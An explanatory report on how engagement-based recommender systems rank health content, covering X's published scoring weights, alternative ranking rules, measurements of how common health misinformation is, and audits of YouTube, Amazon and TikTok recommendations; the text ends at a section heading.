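# How recommender systems can balance user satisfaction against misleading health information

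## What do recommender systems do with health content, and what makes it misleading?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. On TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook, they fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open the app. Health content in the feed includes back exercises, diets, vaccine stories, accounts of living with an illness, and advertisements for supplements. Some of it is sound, but some would leave viewers believing things that the best evidence contradicts. The companies have to keep feeds worth people's time without filling them with bad medical advice, and there is no agreed way to do this.

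Health care providers are still the most common source of health information. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults in October 2025, 85% said they get health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with 36% for social media and 22% for AI chatbots (Salud America!, *Where Do Americans Get Their Health Information?*). But patients usually go to a doctor with a question, while most health content in a feed appears without the user looking for it. Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Americans get information from health and wellness influencers*, found that 40% of US adults ever get health and wellness information from podcasts or influencers (people with large online audiences). Of this group, 67% mostly happen to come across it and 33% mostly look for it. That two-to-one margin leaves room for considerable error, but the figures combine podcasts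 with social media and rely on self-reports, so they do not isolate the recommender's effect.

Someone who searches for "lower back pain exercises" has a specific question and can check each result against it. A feed shows health advice unprompted, between a cooking video and a football clip, and the viewer may never have had the question it answers.

### How a feed arrives at a video

Most large feeds go through the same five steps, though platforms differ in detail. Suppose a woman's lower back has ached for a week, but she has not searched for anything. Scrolling in the evening, she stops at a video of a man demonstrating a stretch, watches for forty seconds and moves on without liking it or commenting.

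The platform has too many videos to score each one for every user, so a fast, rough first stage gathers candidates, typically hundreds or thousands. Some come from accounts she follows. Others come from comparing viewing histories. The system represents every user and every video as a long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until each user's list is similar to those of the videos they tend to watch. Her forty seconds of viewing change her numbers slightly. The next candidates include more stretches, but also a chiropractor, a clip for a posture brace and a man who credits a diet with healing his slipped disc.

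A slower, more detailed model then estimates the probability that she will watch each candidate to the end, like it, comment on it, share it, follow the account or tap "not interested". The model is trained on an enormous log of which videos users saw and whether they did these things. Its inputs include her history, the video's length and subject, and how other people have responded to it.

Scoring combines the probabilities into one number per video, usually a weighted sum whose weights the company chooses. Ordering mostly sorts the videos by that score, but it also prevents long runs from one creator, excludes videos that moderators have removed, and reserves some slots for new material. When the score consists of predicted engagement, this is called engagement-optimised ranking.

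Last, the system learns from her response. If she lingers on the slipped-disc video, the next batch will include more videos like it, and her feed that evening can soon fill up with videos about back pain. The system also logs her behaviour and uses it to predict what other people will do. A video that nobody sees generates no data, so early reactions can strongly affect how many people see it later.

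The log records that she watched for forty seconds, but not why. She may have been in pain, amused, doubtful or distracted. It also doesn't record whether the stretch helps. Software can transcribe what the man says and label the video "back pain", but that label doesn't show whether his claim is true.

Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as watching, liking, sharing or replying. Satisfaction is a user's own judgement that an item or a feed was worth their time, usually measured by survey. Revealed preferences are what a user's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. The two can differ, and one would expect them to with health content. A person with health anxiety, a persistent worry about illness out of proportion to the actual risk, might watch every video about symptoms to the end and still say they would rather not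 have been shown any.

### False, misleading and contested content

Some health content is false. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an influencer who promoted apricot seeds as a cure for cancer and told followers that the warnings against them were a plot. The seeds do not treat cancer, and they contain enough cyanide to be dangerous.

Other content misleads without saying anything false. In early 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death and the official investigation mentioned in the headline were both real, and the body of the article acknowledged that nobody yet knew the cause. But one death among a very large number of vaccinations doesn't show how risky the vaccine is, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine kills healthy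 people.

Contested content is a separate category because health authorities disagree about it. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues screening guidelines, advised women to have a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. Britain's National Health Service invites women every three years, starting at about 50. A video that recommends either schedule follows official guidance, and would be misleading only if it presented the question as settled.

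For a study of feeds, a suitable definition of misleading health information is content likely to leave a viewer with a belief that the best evidence contradicts, even if no sentence in it is false. This definition includes the apricot seeds and the doctor's headline but excludes an honest video about mammograms.

Researchers have not agreed on this meaning or any other. *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 papers from 2016 to 2022, most of them about a specific health issue and many about COVID-19 or vaccines. Where the papers defined misinformation, they usually did so by its falsehood or its distance from the scientific evidence. In practice they used the word much more broadly, applying it to persuasive campaigns, unwelcome opinions, personal stories and true information out of context. One study of parents who did not intend to vaccinate their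 daughters against human papillomavirus (HPV) counted the opinion that the vaccine was unnecessary as misinformation. Another paper described a concern that members of a fertility forum were recommending drugs to each other without knowing why the recipient was infertile, although some of their advice was technically correct.

The papers agreed least about who should decide when the evidence is thin. Most relied on science or on reputable institutions. A study of parenting groups on Facebook, for example, counted as misinformation anything that appeared to contradict the childhood vaccination advice of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics. That rule is clear, but it doesn't cover points on which the two bodies differ. Pope and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which as many as 85% of papers did not define misinformation.

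How misleading content is defined determines which content gets attention, and the best evidence that this matters comes from the 2021 vaccine campaign. In a study published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand treated the harm of a Facebook link as its persuasive effect multiplied by the number of people who see it. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. In randomised experiments, the researchers showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. The one attribute that reliably predicted this change was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine harms health, and whether the headline was true made little difference. Using crowd ratings and language-processing software, they then predicted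 the persuasive effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The doctor's story alone drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen roughly estimates that 3 million more people might have got vaccinated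 had they not seen the unflagged content.

That last number deserves caution because it relies on two extrapolations, one from survey answers about intentions to actual injections and the other from 130 headlines to more than 13,000. The study also covers only links about COVID-19 vaccines, so it excludes other health subjects and any videos and photographs that users posted directly to Facebook. The gap between flagged and unflagged content is much more reliable, because it comes mostly from the difference in views, which is based on Facebook's own data. A platform that acted only on claims that fact-checkers had marked false would have left nearly all of the estimated effect in place.

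### How common it is

Published estimates of the share of health content that is misleading range from almost none to almost all. *Nutrition in the Influencer Era* (Shine and Minehan, November 2026) gives an estimate near the top of that range for nutrition posts. The researchers collected 37,364 posts that 100 popular influencers had put on Instagram and TikTok between March 2024 and March 2025, drew 1,000 at random and classed 785 (78.5%) as nutrition misinformation. Only 24 of the influencers had nutrition qualifications that the researchers could verify. The misleading posts relied on fear, absolute rules about food and a moralised idea of health, and many were used to sell something. Harrison Dupré, reporting on the same study, adds that 76 of the influencers promoted supplements, 46 sold paid advice, and most of the promotions were not disclosed as advertisements.

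Shine and Minehan's figure of 78.5% applies to posts from accounts chosen for their popularity and subject, so it doesn't estimate the share of bad advice in a person's feed. A feed also includes posts from hospitals, small creators and friends, and many that have nothing to do with health. They sampled posts at random, so one with a few thousand views was as likely to be selected as one with millions. If, hypothetically, one in twenty videos in a person's feed were about nutrition and all of those came from influencers like these, misleading nutrition advice would make up about 4% of the feed. The share could be many times higher for someone who watches diet videos every night, and close to zero for someone who never does.

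Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people see. Its team gathered about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, then drew a sample in which each post's chance of selection was proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform and country. About 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok were false or misleading, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. The study covered health, the war in Ukraine, climate, migration and national politics. Health accounted for 43% of all the misleading posts and about 80% of those on Instagram.

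These figures cover only posts on the chosen topics, not whole feeds. The team found posts by keyword, and half the keywords were either typical of misinformation or ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects". The fact-checkers then set aside entertainment, sport and other off-topic posts. So the TikTok figure means that a quarter of what people watched on five contentious topics was false or misleading. The way posts were selected also explains how the figure for Instagram can be 8% in one study, while a figure that includes Instagram is 78.5% in another, without either being wrong. An earlier pilot by the company TrustLab instead measured the share of misinformation in search results for suspect terms. Science Feedback calls this findability and separates it from what people meet by chance in everyday browsing.

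The measured share of misleading content depends at least as much on how "misleading" is defined as on how posts are sampled. *Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok* (2026) rated 177 videos from the six most viewed hashtags on mental disorders and found 33% incorrect, 18% overgeneralised, 29% personal experience and 19% correct. Counting only the incorrect videos as misinformation gives 33%, and adding the overgeneralised ones gives 51%. A reader who also distrusts anecdote, as several of the research teams in Pope and colleagues' sample did, could put the figure at 81%. Science Feedback had a similar difficulty classifying what it calls borderline posts, which support a misleading story without stating an outright falsehood. When it includes these and abusive posts in the count, TikTok's share rises from 25% to 43% and Instagram's from 8% to 16%.

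The share of misleading posts also varies by subject. *Pharmacological topics of interest for young people* (2025) found misinformation in 32% of 121 TikTok posts about medicines. Among videos about the new obesity drugs, *Accuracy, potential harm, weight stigma, and commercial influence* (2026) rated 47% inaccurate on TikTok and 39% on YouTube Shorts, and another fifth to a third gave too little information to judge. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) reviewed 69 studies from before March 2019 and found that the share of misleading posts in individual studies ranged from 0% to 98%. It ranged from 1% to 43% even among studies of the same subject on the same platform, vaccine posts on Twitter.

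Surveys do not settle how much health misinformation people see. In *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains*, Çeleğen and Sarıöz (2026) pooled eight surveys in which between 10% and 87% of respondents reported encountering it. The average was 59%, but the surveys differed so much that they decline to treat it as an estimate for any real population. The 10% came from a 2022 US national survey, but other papers using the same survey reported about 35%. The 87% came from Saudi Arabia, where researchers showed people specific claims about teeth and asked whether they had seen any of them before. A more basic problem with asking people is that those who believe a false claim will usually not report it as misinformation.

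*Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Kbaier, Kane and colleagues, 2024), a review of 70 sources, concluded that users want trustworthy health information but often lack the knowledge to recognise it. Training may help less than expected. In a survey of 1,137 WhatsApp users in India that the review describes, health professionals were no less vulnerable to false messages than people in other occupations. The usual cues are also unreliable. Science Feedback found videos in which AI-generated avatars pose as medical professionals, and only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample carried a visible label. Just 18% of Americans who follow health influencers or podcasts told Stocking and colleagues that the advice was extremely or very different from what they hear from health care providers.

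A platform can therefore record in great detail how people react to a health video and still have no measure of whether the video is true, and its users can't supply one. The woman with the sore back can show by her behaviour that the slipped-disc video held her attention, and she can say in a survey that she found it helpful. The platform can't learn from either whether the diet works, but it still has to decide what to show her next.

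## Why would ranking for engagement favour misleading health content?

A platform's ranking can promote bad medical advice without the company intending it. A post promoting a false cure will rank above a careful explanation if it draws more of the reactions that the score counts. Whether this happens depends on which reactions the company counts, how much weight it gives each one, and how people respond to the two kinds of post. Much of the detailed research on this question is about X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published the reactions it counts and their weights.

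### How the score adds up

X's score is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the estimated probability that a particular user who sees the post will take action k, such as replying, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. In 2023 Twitter published its weights, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. The weights were not in the released code, because the company changes them often and stores them separately.

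The weights have changed since then. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, lists those that X published in August 2026. A reply now counts for 5.0, while reposts and likes are still at 1.0 and 0.5. Copying a post's link to share it elsewhere counts for 20, forty times as much as a like. X also subtracts 43.2 if the user taps "not interested" and 234 if the user reports the post. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the reaction, not by a count of reactions. The average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of the public code, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at minus 55.72 in a more recent version.

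To see what a weighted sum does, take two invented health posts. The ranker, the model that estimates the probabilities, gives a miracle-cure post a 2% chance of a reply from some user, a 10% chance of a repost and a 60% chance of a like. It gives a sound explainer 3%, 3% and 30%. With the 2023 weights, the cure scores

13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.67

and the explainer scores

13.5 × 0.03 + 1.0 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.585.

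The cure post ranks higher, even though the user is 50% more likely to reply to the explainer. The score is a weighted sum, so a higher chance of one reaction can offset a lower chance of another. Under the 2023 weights, one percentage point of reply probability counts as much as 27 points of like probability. The cure post's reply probability is one point lower, which reduces its score by 0.135 relative to the explainer, but its higher repost and like probabilities add 0.22. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0 makes the difference in replies matter less, so the cure post's lead grows, with scores of 0.50 against 0.33.

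A different formula can require considered reactions before quick ones count. Let S_slow be the weighted replies and S_fast the weighted reposts and likes, and let the score be S_slow × (1 + S_fast). Quick reactions then only multiply the reply score, and a post with no predicted replies scores zero however many people would like it. The cure now gets 0.27 × 1.40, or about 0.38, and the explainer gets 0.405 × 1.18, or about 0.48, so the explainer now ranks above the cure.

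A reply weight above 22 would also put this explainer first under the ordinary sum. But at a weight of 25, the cure post would return to first place if its chance of a repost rose from 10% to 15%. Raising the reply weight means a post needs more likes or reposts to make up for fewer replies, but it can still make up for them.

The example leaves out the deductions for negative feedback. Under the August 2026 weights, a 1% chance that the user taps "not interested" would take 0.43 off the cure's score of 0.50. That helps a user who is tired of miracle cures. It probably does much less for a user who is ill and hopes one of them works, because that user has no reason to tap the button.

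### A test on election posts

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) tested whether real posts behave like the invented ones. They start from psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Liking or reposting takes one click, often without reading, while replying or quoting means reading the post and composing something. If unreliable content mostly attracts quick reactions, a ranking score that lets quick reactions substitute for slow ones will give that content more exposure than a score that doesn't.

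Li and Gao used about 40 million X posts on the 2024 US election, written while the 2023 version of the platform's ranking was running. Nobody had checked the individual claims, so they used source credibility, a rating of the publisher, as a proxy for each claim's accuracy. A post counted as low-credibility if all its links to rated sites went to publishers on a list of unreliable ones, and as high-credibility if they all went to mainstream outlets on a second list. Only about 2% of the posts got either label.

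As expected, low-credibility posts received fewer replies and more reposts than high-credibility posts with the same total engagement, though the difference was modest. Low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, compared with 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts for high-credibility posts. Likes were about equal. On average, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on a low-credibility post, compared with 46.4% on a high-credibility one.

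To test other scoring rules, Li and Gao had to build their own ranker, because Twitter had not released the trained one. Theirs uses 18 facts about the account, the post and the time of posting, while the original uses several thousand. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts 100 times under each scoring rule, changing only the rule. A post's score determines how many people see it, and the ranker's probabilities determine how many of them react. As a check, they compared simulated exposure under the ordinary sum with real view counts for 18,884 posts. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% on X.

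The multiplying rule from the example moved exposure away from low-credibility posts, but a threshold gate did so more strongly. The gate keeps the weighted sum and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1:

S = (S_slow + S_fast) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(S_slow − θ)/c))

The multiplier is one half when the slow part equals the threshold θ, approaches 1 as the slow part rises above θ, and approaches 0 as it falls below. The constant c sets how abrupt the change is. With θ at 1 and c at 0.5, the settings used for the main results, the invented cure would drop to 0.126 and the explainer to 0.136, narrowly putting the explainer first again.

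With θ at 2, the gate reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8% and raised high-credibility posts' share by 6.4%, both in relative terms. These figures imply that the low-credibility share fell from roughly 44% to 41%, in a test set where half the posts were low-credibility. The simulation predicted no loss of engagement. The top tenth of the ranking stayed the same, and the exposure that moved went to posts that the ranker predicted would get more reactions. These predictions come from the rebuilt ranker, and Li and Gao have not tested the gate on users. The gate also penalised many high-credibility posts. With θ at 1, it cut the scores of 63.4% of low-credibility posts by more than half, but did the same to 47.3% of high-credibility ones.

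Changing the weights worked much less well. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% moved exposure towards low-credibility posts, which they call widening the credibility gap. Even setting the weights for likes and reposts to zero achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. The weights that X adopted in 2026 barely changed the balance.

The word "gap" is confusing here because a rule that "narrows the gap" in this study pushes low-credibility posts further behind. Those posts already averaged about a third as many views on X as high-credibility ones. The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Unreliable publishers get less exposure than reliable ones under a weighted sum, but more than they would under a score that required replies.

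It is uncertain how much of this carries over to health, because the posts were about an election, the effect of the gate comes from a simulation, and the labels describe websites. More importantly for health, when Li and Gao had an AI model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts, the gate lowered the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They also checked 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X's users. Nearly all of these notes rated the post as misleading. The posts with notes relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without one, so the gate would again have lowered them slightly less.

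The gate therefore acts against unreliable publishers but doesn't specifically target misleading claims. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination would probably count as high-credibility on a list like this one, and the 2021 vaccine campaign suggests that such stories do most of the harm. Li and Gao had more success when they added a simple text classifier, trained on the 400 rated posts, and gave it a small weight. Misleading posts then moved down more than others, and the gate kept most of its effect. That fits their explanation of the failure, which is that predicted likes and replies contain very little information about whether a claim is true.

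### Angry replies

The gate also depends on replies being a sign of thought. Li and Gao offer some support for this, finding that longer posts and posts by users who appear on many other users' lists draw relatively more replies, while posts with many capital letters draw relatively more reposts. But angry or disgusted language made very little difference to the balance between replies and reposts, when it should have made a large difference if anger mainly produced quick clicks. Angry people are also willing to make the effort to write a reply.

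X's experience supports this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). X then multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts from friends, which Bier wrote cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but a company has little reason to invent this fault. The study behind the article found that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions, and that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values.

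*Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) describes users who reply to a post to dispute its credibility. If a nurse replies to a post promoting a miracle cure that it doesn't work and that nobody should stop treatment for it, later readers may benefit. But the platform logs the correction as a reply, and a ranker trained on that log will predict more replies to similar posts and score them higher.

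Suppose a third post claims that a vaccine is killing children, and this infuriates doctors and parents, so the ranker predicts many replies and few likes.

| Invented post | Reply | Repost | Like | Sum, 2023 weights | Sum, reply weight 5.0 | S_slow × (1 + S_fast), 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle cure | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sound explainer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.585 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
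| Vaccine claim that starts a fight | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The vaccine claim ranks first when replies have a high weight and the cure ranks first when they have a low one, but the explainer ranks last either way. The multiplying rule moves the explainer above the cure but leaves the vaccine claim far ahead of both. Any rule that treats replies as evidence of quality will favour posts that people argue about, and people do argue about vaccines.

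X seems to be looking for a way to discount some replies. According to Mick, it now labels posts that push people to respond, and under a rule in its code, these posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. Even if it is, it may miss sincere false claims that make people angry, because it targets posts that try to draw replies.

### Why two findings about engagement seem to conflict

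Li and Gao found that high-credibility posts draw more engagement in total. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) found that a user's lower-quality posts draw more engagement than the same user's higher-quality ones. Both can be true because only the second finding compares posts by the same user.

Mosleh and colleagues collected nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated each site's quality from 0 to 1 by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Then they compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, which removes the effect of differences between users in follower count or writing skill. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same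 person's links to the highest-quality sites. Lower-quality links had the advantage on all seven platforms. High-quality news was still much more common and got far more engagement overall.

A hospital with a million followers might post only sound advice and get 2,000 likes per post, while a wellness influencer with 10,000 followers gets 100 likes for a sound post and 107 for a misleading one. Sound advice would get far more likes in total, but the influencer would still have a small incentive to post misleading advice.

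Ranking can't fully explain the 7%. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically, so Mosleh and colleagues suspect that people prefer content that is new, negative or moralising. Much of the difference came from weak engagement with links to large, respected papers such as the *New York Times*, and less from unusually high engagement with bad sites. On X, the only platform with view counts, low quality was only a fifth as strongly associated with views as with engagement. Ranking by engagement could turn people's preference for poor sources into extra exposure for those sources, but on X it seems to have done so only in part.

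This evidence is about news, and it is observational, so something else about the posts could explain part of the difference. It also leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where many people come across health videos, because Mosleh and colleagues could not collect individual users' posts there.

### Do misleading health posts draw more engagement?

The direct evidence on health is thin and mixed. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) summarises earlier research on cancer posts, which found that misinformation often received more engagement than true or high-quality information. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health content, found no strong correlation between a video's accuracy and its views, its likes or its creator's follower count.

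A third study, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), compared misleading posts with one another. Those about health drew fewer likes and views, while AI-generated ones got about 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than the rest. Posts with a video got 46% more reposts than posts without pictures or video. The study doesn't show how misleading posts compare with accurate ones, but it suggests that format may matter as much as falsehood. Fact-checkers have found health videos featuring AI-generated doctors, which combine AI generation and video, the two features that drew more engagement.

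A correlation across many accounts can also hide the advantage that Mosleh and colleagues found for misleading posts over other posts by the same creator. If hospitals have large followings and post sound advice, their popularity will offset that advantage, and 7% would be easy to miss. None of the three health studies reports a comparison of posts by the same creator. The safest reading is that misleading health posts do about as well as sound ones on some subjects and better on others, but nobody has reliably measured how much better.

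Even if engagement were uncorrelated with accuracy, ranking by engagement would be a problem for a platform, because the feed would show good and bad advice in whatever proportion creators supply it.

Most of these figures also measure likes and shares, while a video feed depends heavily on watch time. Watching takes even less effort than liking, since the viewer only has to not scroll away. Narayanan approved of the 2023 formula partly because it appeared to leave out this kind of signal. He expected ranking by watch time to amplify content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never choose to share it. According to Antipov, X's model was also predicting long views by August 2026. A frightening video about symptoms could plausibly get long views even from people who would never share it.

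### What creators gain from fear and hope

Creators can see how their videos perform, and they adjust what they make. One who posts a calm video about cholesterol and an alarming one about seed oils will know by the evening which did better. This can change what gets made even when creators believe everything they say, because if alarming videos find larger audiences, the people who make them gain followers faster and others copy them.

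*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* draws on earlier research to describe dread and wish as the two main elements of health misinformation. A dread message warns that something ordinary is poisoning you, and a wish message promises a cure your doctor hasn't mentioned. Dread followed by wish also makes an effective sales pitch, because the first message creates a worry and the second offers to relieve it for a price. Shine and Minehan found both fear and selling among the nutrition influencers they sampled.

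Creators can earn much more from selling products than from views. As an invented example, suppose a video gets 100,000 views and the platform pays its creator $50 for them. If one viewer in a thousand buys a supplement on which the creator makes $20, the creator earns $2,000 from sales. A more frightening version that persuades two viewers in a thousand would earn $4,000 from the same number of views. Sound advice often gives the creator nothing to sell, as when a physiotherapist tells people with back pain to stay active and give it a few weeks.

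Organisations with better information also tend to have less money to promote it. Li, O'Hara and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Health Information Recommendation Using Crowdsourced Refinement in Web-Based Health Information Applications*, argue that search engines and social platforms built their ranking around commercial aims, and that research bodies and health charities often can't afford to compete with companies for high rankings. They cite a review in which more than half of the YouTube videos on vaccination, and on light and laser treatment for psoriasis, showed commercial bias. That is evidence about what companies and creators supply, but it doesn't show that ranking favoured those videos.

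Creators also respond to the weights. According to Mick's reading of the code, X checks for posts that ask people to copy the link, the action worth 20 points, and for "like if you agree" posts. These checks suggest that some people write posts to fit the formula. A better score could reduce the reward for frightening people into reacting. It would do less about the supplement sales, since a creator can make a good living from a few worried buyers without a large audience.

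## What have tests of real platforms found about health recommendations?

Published weights and simulations show how a ranker could favour bad health advice. To find out what a platform does recommend, researchers run an algorithm audit, which tests the recommender from outside. They usually use scripted accounts, in which software imitates a person watching, and record what the platform shows. Audits don't require help from companies, which rarely offer it.

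### How an audit works

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit from March 2021 that illustrates each step of the process. The researchers gave their accounts the same age and location so that only viewing history would differ. Each account first ran five searches to record a starting point. It then watched 40 popular videos promoting a false claim, for up to 30 minutes each, followed by 40 videos debunking the same claim. The software saved the recommendations beside each video and repeated the searches after every second video. The researchers then watched a selection of the recorded videos and labelled them as promoting the claim, debunking it or neither.

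Here the researchers compared each account with itself, before and after. Other audits add a control account with no particular history. Both designs have to allow for chance, because a recommender treats even identical accounts differently. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran two TikTok accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only 10% on average (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). A difference between one test account and one control account could therefore easily be due to chance.

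A well-run audit can show what the system offers in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way, which recommendations they would choose, or what they would believe afterwards. Few people, for example, watch 40 anti-vaccine videos in a row. Records of real people's viewing show actual behaviour, but they mix what the recommender offered with what the person wanted anyway. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, attribute much of the disagreement about whether YouTube radicalises people to this difference in method. As a compromise, they gave scripted accounts a history before testing them, as most of the health audits also do.

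### Vaccines on YouTube, Amazon and TikTok

Tomlein and colleagues tested five topics, of which only vaccines concerned health. They scored a video as 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores of the top ten recommendations.

| Topic | At the start | After 40 misleading videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
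| 9/11 conspiracies | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| "Chemtrails" | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

For vaccines, the share of misleading recommendations rose from 2% to 13% and then fell to zero, while the share of debunking videos tripled to 37% by the end. For the 9/11 accounts, the misleading share rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. On the other three topics, watching misleading videos made no statistically clear difference. Search results did not get worse on any topic.

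Watching debunking videos seems to have undone the vaccine bubble, but the measurements aren't fully comparable. The team labelled the recommendations beside the video the account was watching, but not those on the homepage. The first two measurements come from the pages of misleading videos, while the last comes from the pages of debunking ones. YouTube may well suggest debunking videos beside a debunking video whatever the viewer watched before, in which case some of the recovery was due to the page rather than the new watch history.

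Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with a similar audit from 2019. They expected an improvement because YouTube had promised one, but the recommendations for vaccines had become worse. Misleading videos rose from 1% to 8% of the top six recommendations, while debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%. The researchers suspect that new videos about COVID-19 account for part of this, which would mean that the content had changed more than the algorithm.

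Juneja and Mitra (2021) found worse results on Amazon in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*. They ran 48 vaccine-related searches every day for 15 days without logging in, then opened the pages of the top results. Of the products in the search results, 10.5% promoted health misinformation and 9.0% debunked it. Of the products that Amazon recommended on those pages, 13% promoted it and 2% debunked it. That gap of 11 percentage points counts each product once. Counting every appearance widens it to 42 points, because Amazon showed the misleading products far more often. A shopper who opened a book defending vaccines got more misleading suggestions than one who opened a neutral product.

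In a second test, 36 logged-in accounts built up a history over a week, and four accounts without a history served as a comparison for the search results. Clicking on a misleading product brought more misleading products to the account's homepage, and surprisingly, it did so more than clicking on the same product and adding it to the cart. Juneja and Mitra counted homeopathy and supplements with unapproved claims as misinformation along with anti-vaccine books, so the figures cover more than vaccines. A shop's "customers also bought" list also depends on purchases, which a video feed doesn't have.

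These results are five years old, and a newer test on TikTok had very different results. In September 2025, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues had accounts watch, like and bookmark 25 videos on one side of a single topic (*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, 2026). For the next 15 days, each account spent up to an hour a day on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, and responded only to matching videos and cooking videos. Accounts that had started with US politics soon had feeds that were 60% to 80% political. Accounts that had started with vaccine misinformation saw an average of about two vaccine videos in the 15 days, and cooking videos gradually took over their feeds.

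TikTok can rebuild a feed around an interest within days, but it didn't do so for vaccines. The audit doesn't show whether the company removes anti-vaccine videos, demotes them or has few to offer. A general shortage of vaccine videos seems unlikely because vaccine hashtags were about as popular as political ones, but that measure includes pro-vaccine videos. Strangely, accounts that had started with pro-vaccine videos encountered more anti-vaccine videos than accounts that had sought them out. This may be because vaccines remained a topic in the pro-vaccine accounts' feeds, which exposed them to both sides.

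### Abortion on YouTube

In July 2022 YouTube announced that it would remove false claims about abortion. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, later used six accounts to check the site's recommendations. Three of the accounts tested for misinformation. One had a history of medical lectures, one had a history of conspiracy videos, and one had no history. They searched for phrases such as "abortion causes cancer" and followed the recommendations from video to video. The six accounts collected 11,174 different videos in total.

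Only about 4% of the most prominent recommendations were misleading, and an account's history made little difference. The account with the medical history received the fewest debunking videos.

The finding is encouraging, but it is based on very few labelled videos. One person labelled the top 1% of each account's videos, roughly 200 across the three accounts, so the 4% represents about eight misleading videos. The accounts watched each abortion video for only about ten seconds, which is a weak sign of interest. They also watched so many of them that any effect of the earlier history may have worn off. Nobody had run the same test before July 2022, so the low figure can't be attributed to the new policy.

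### Mental health on TikTok

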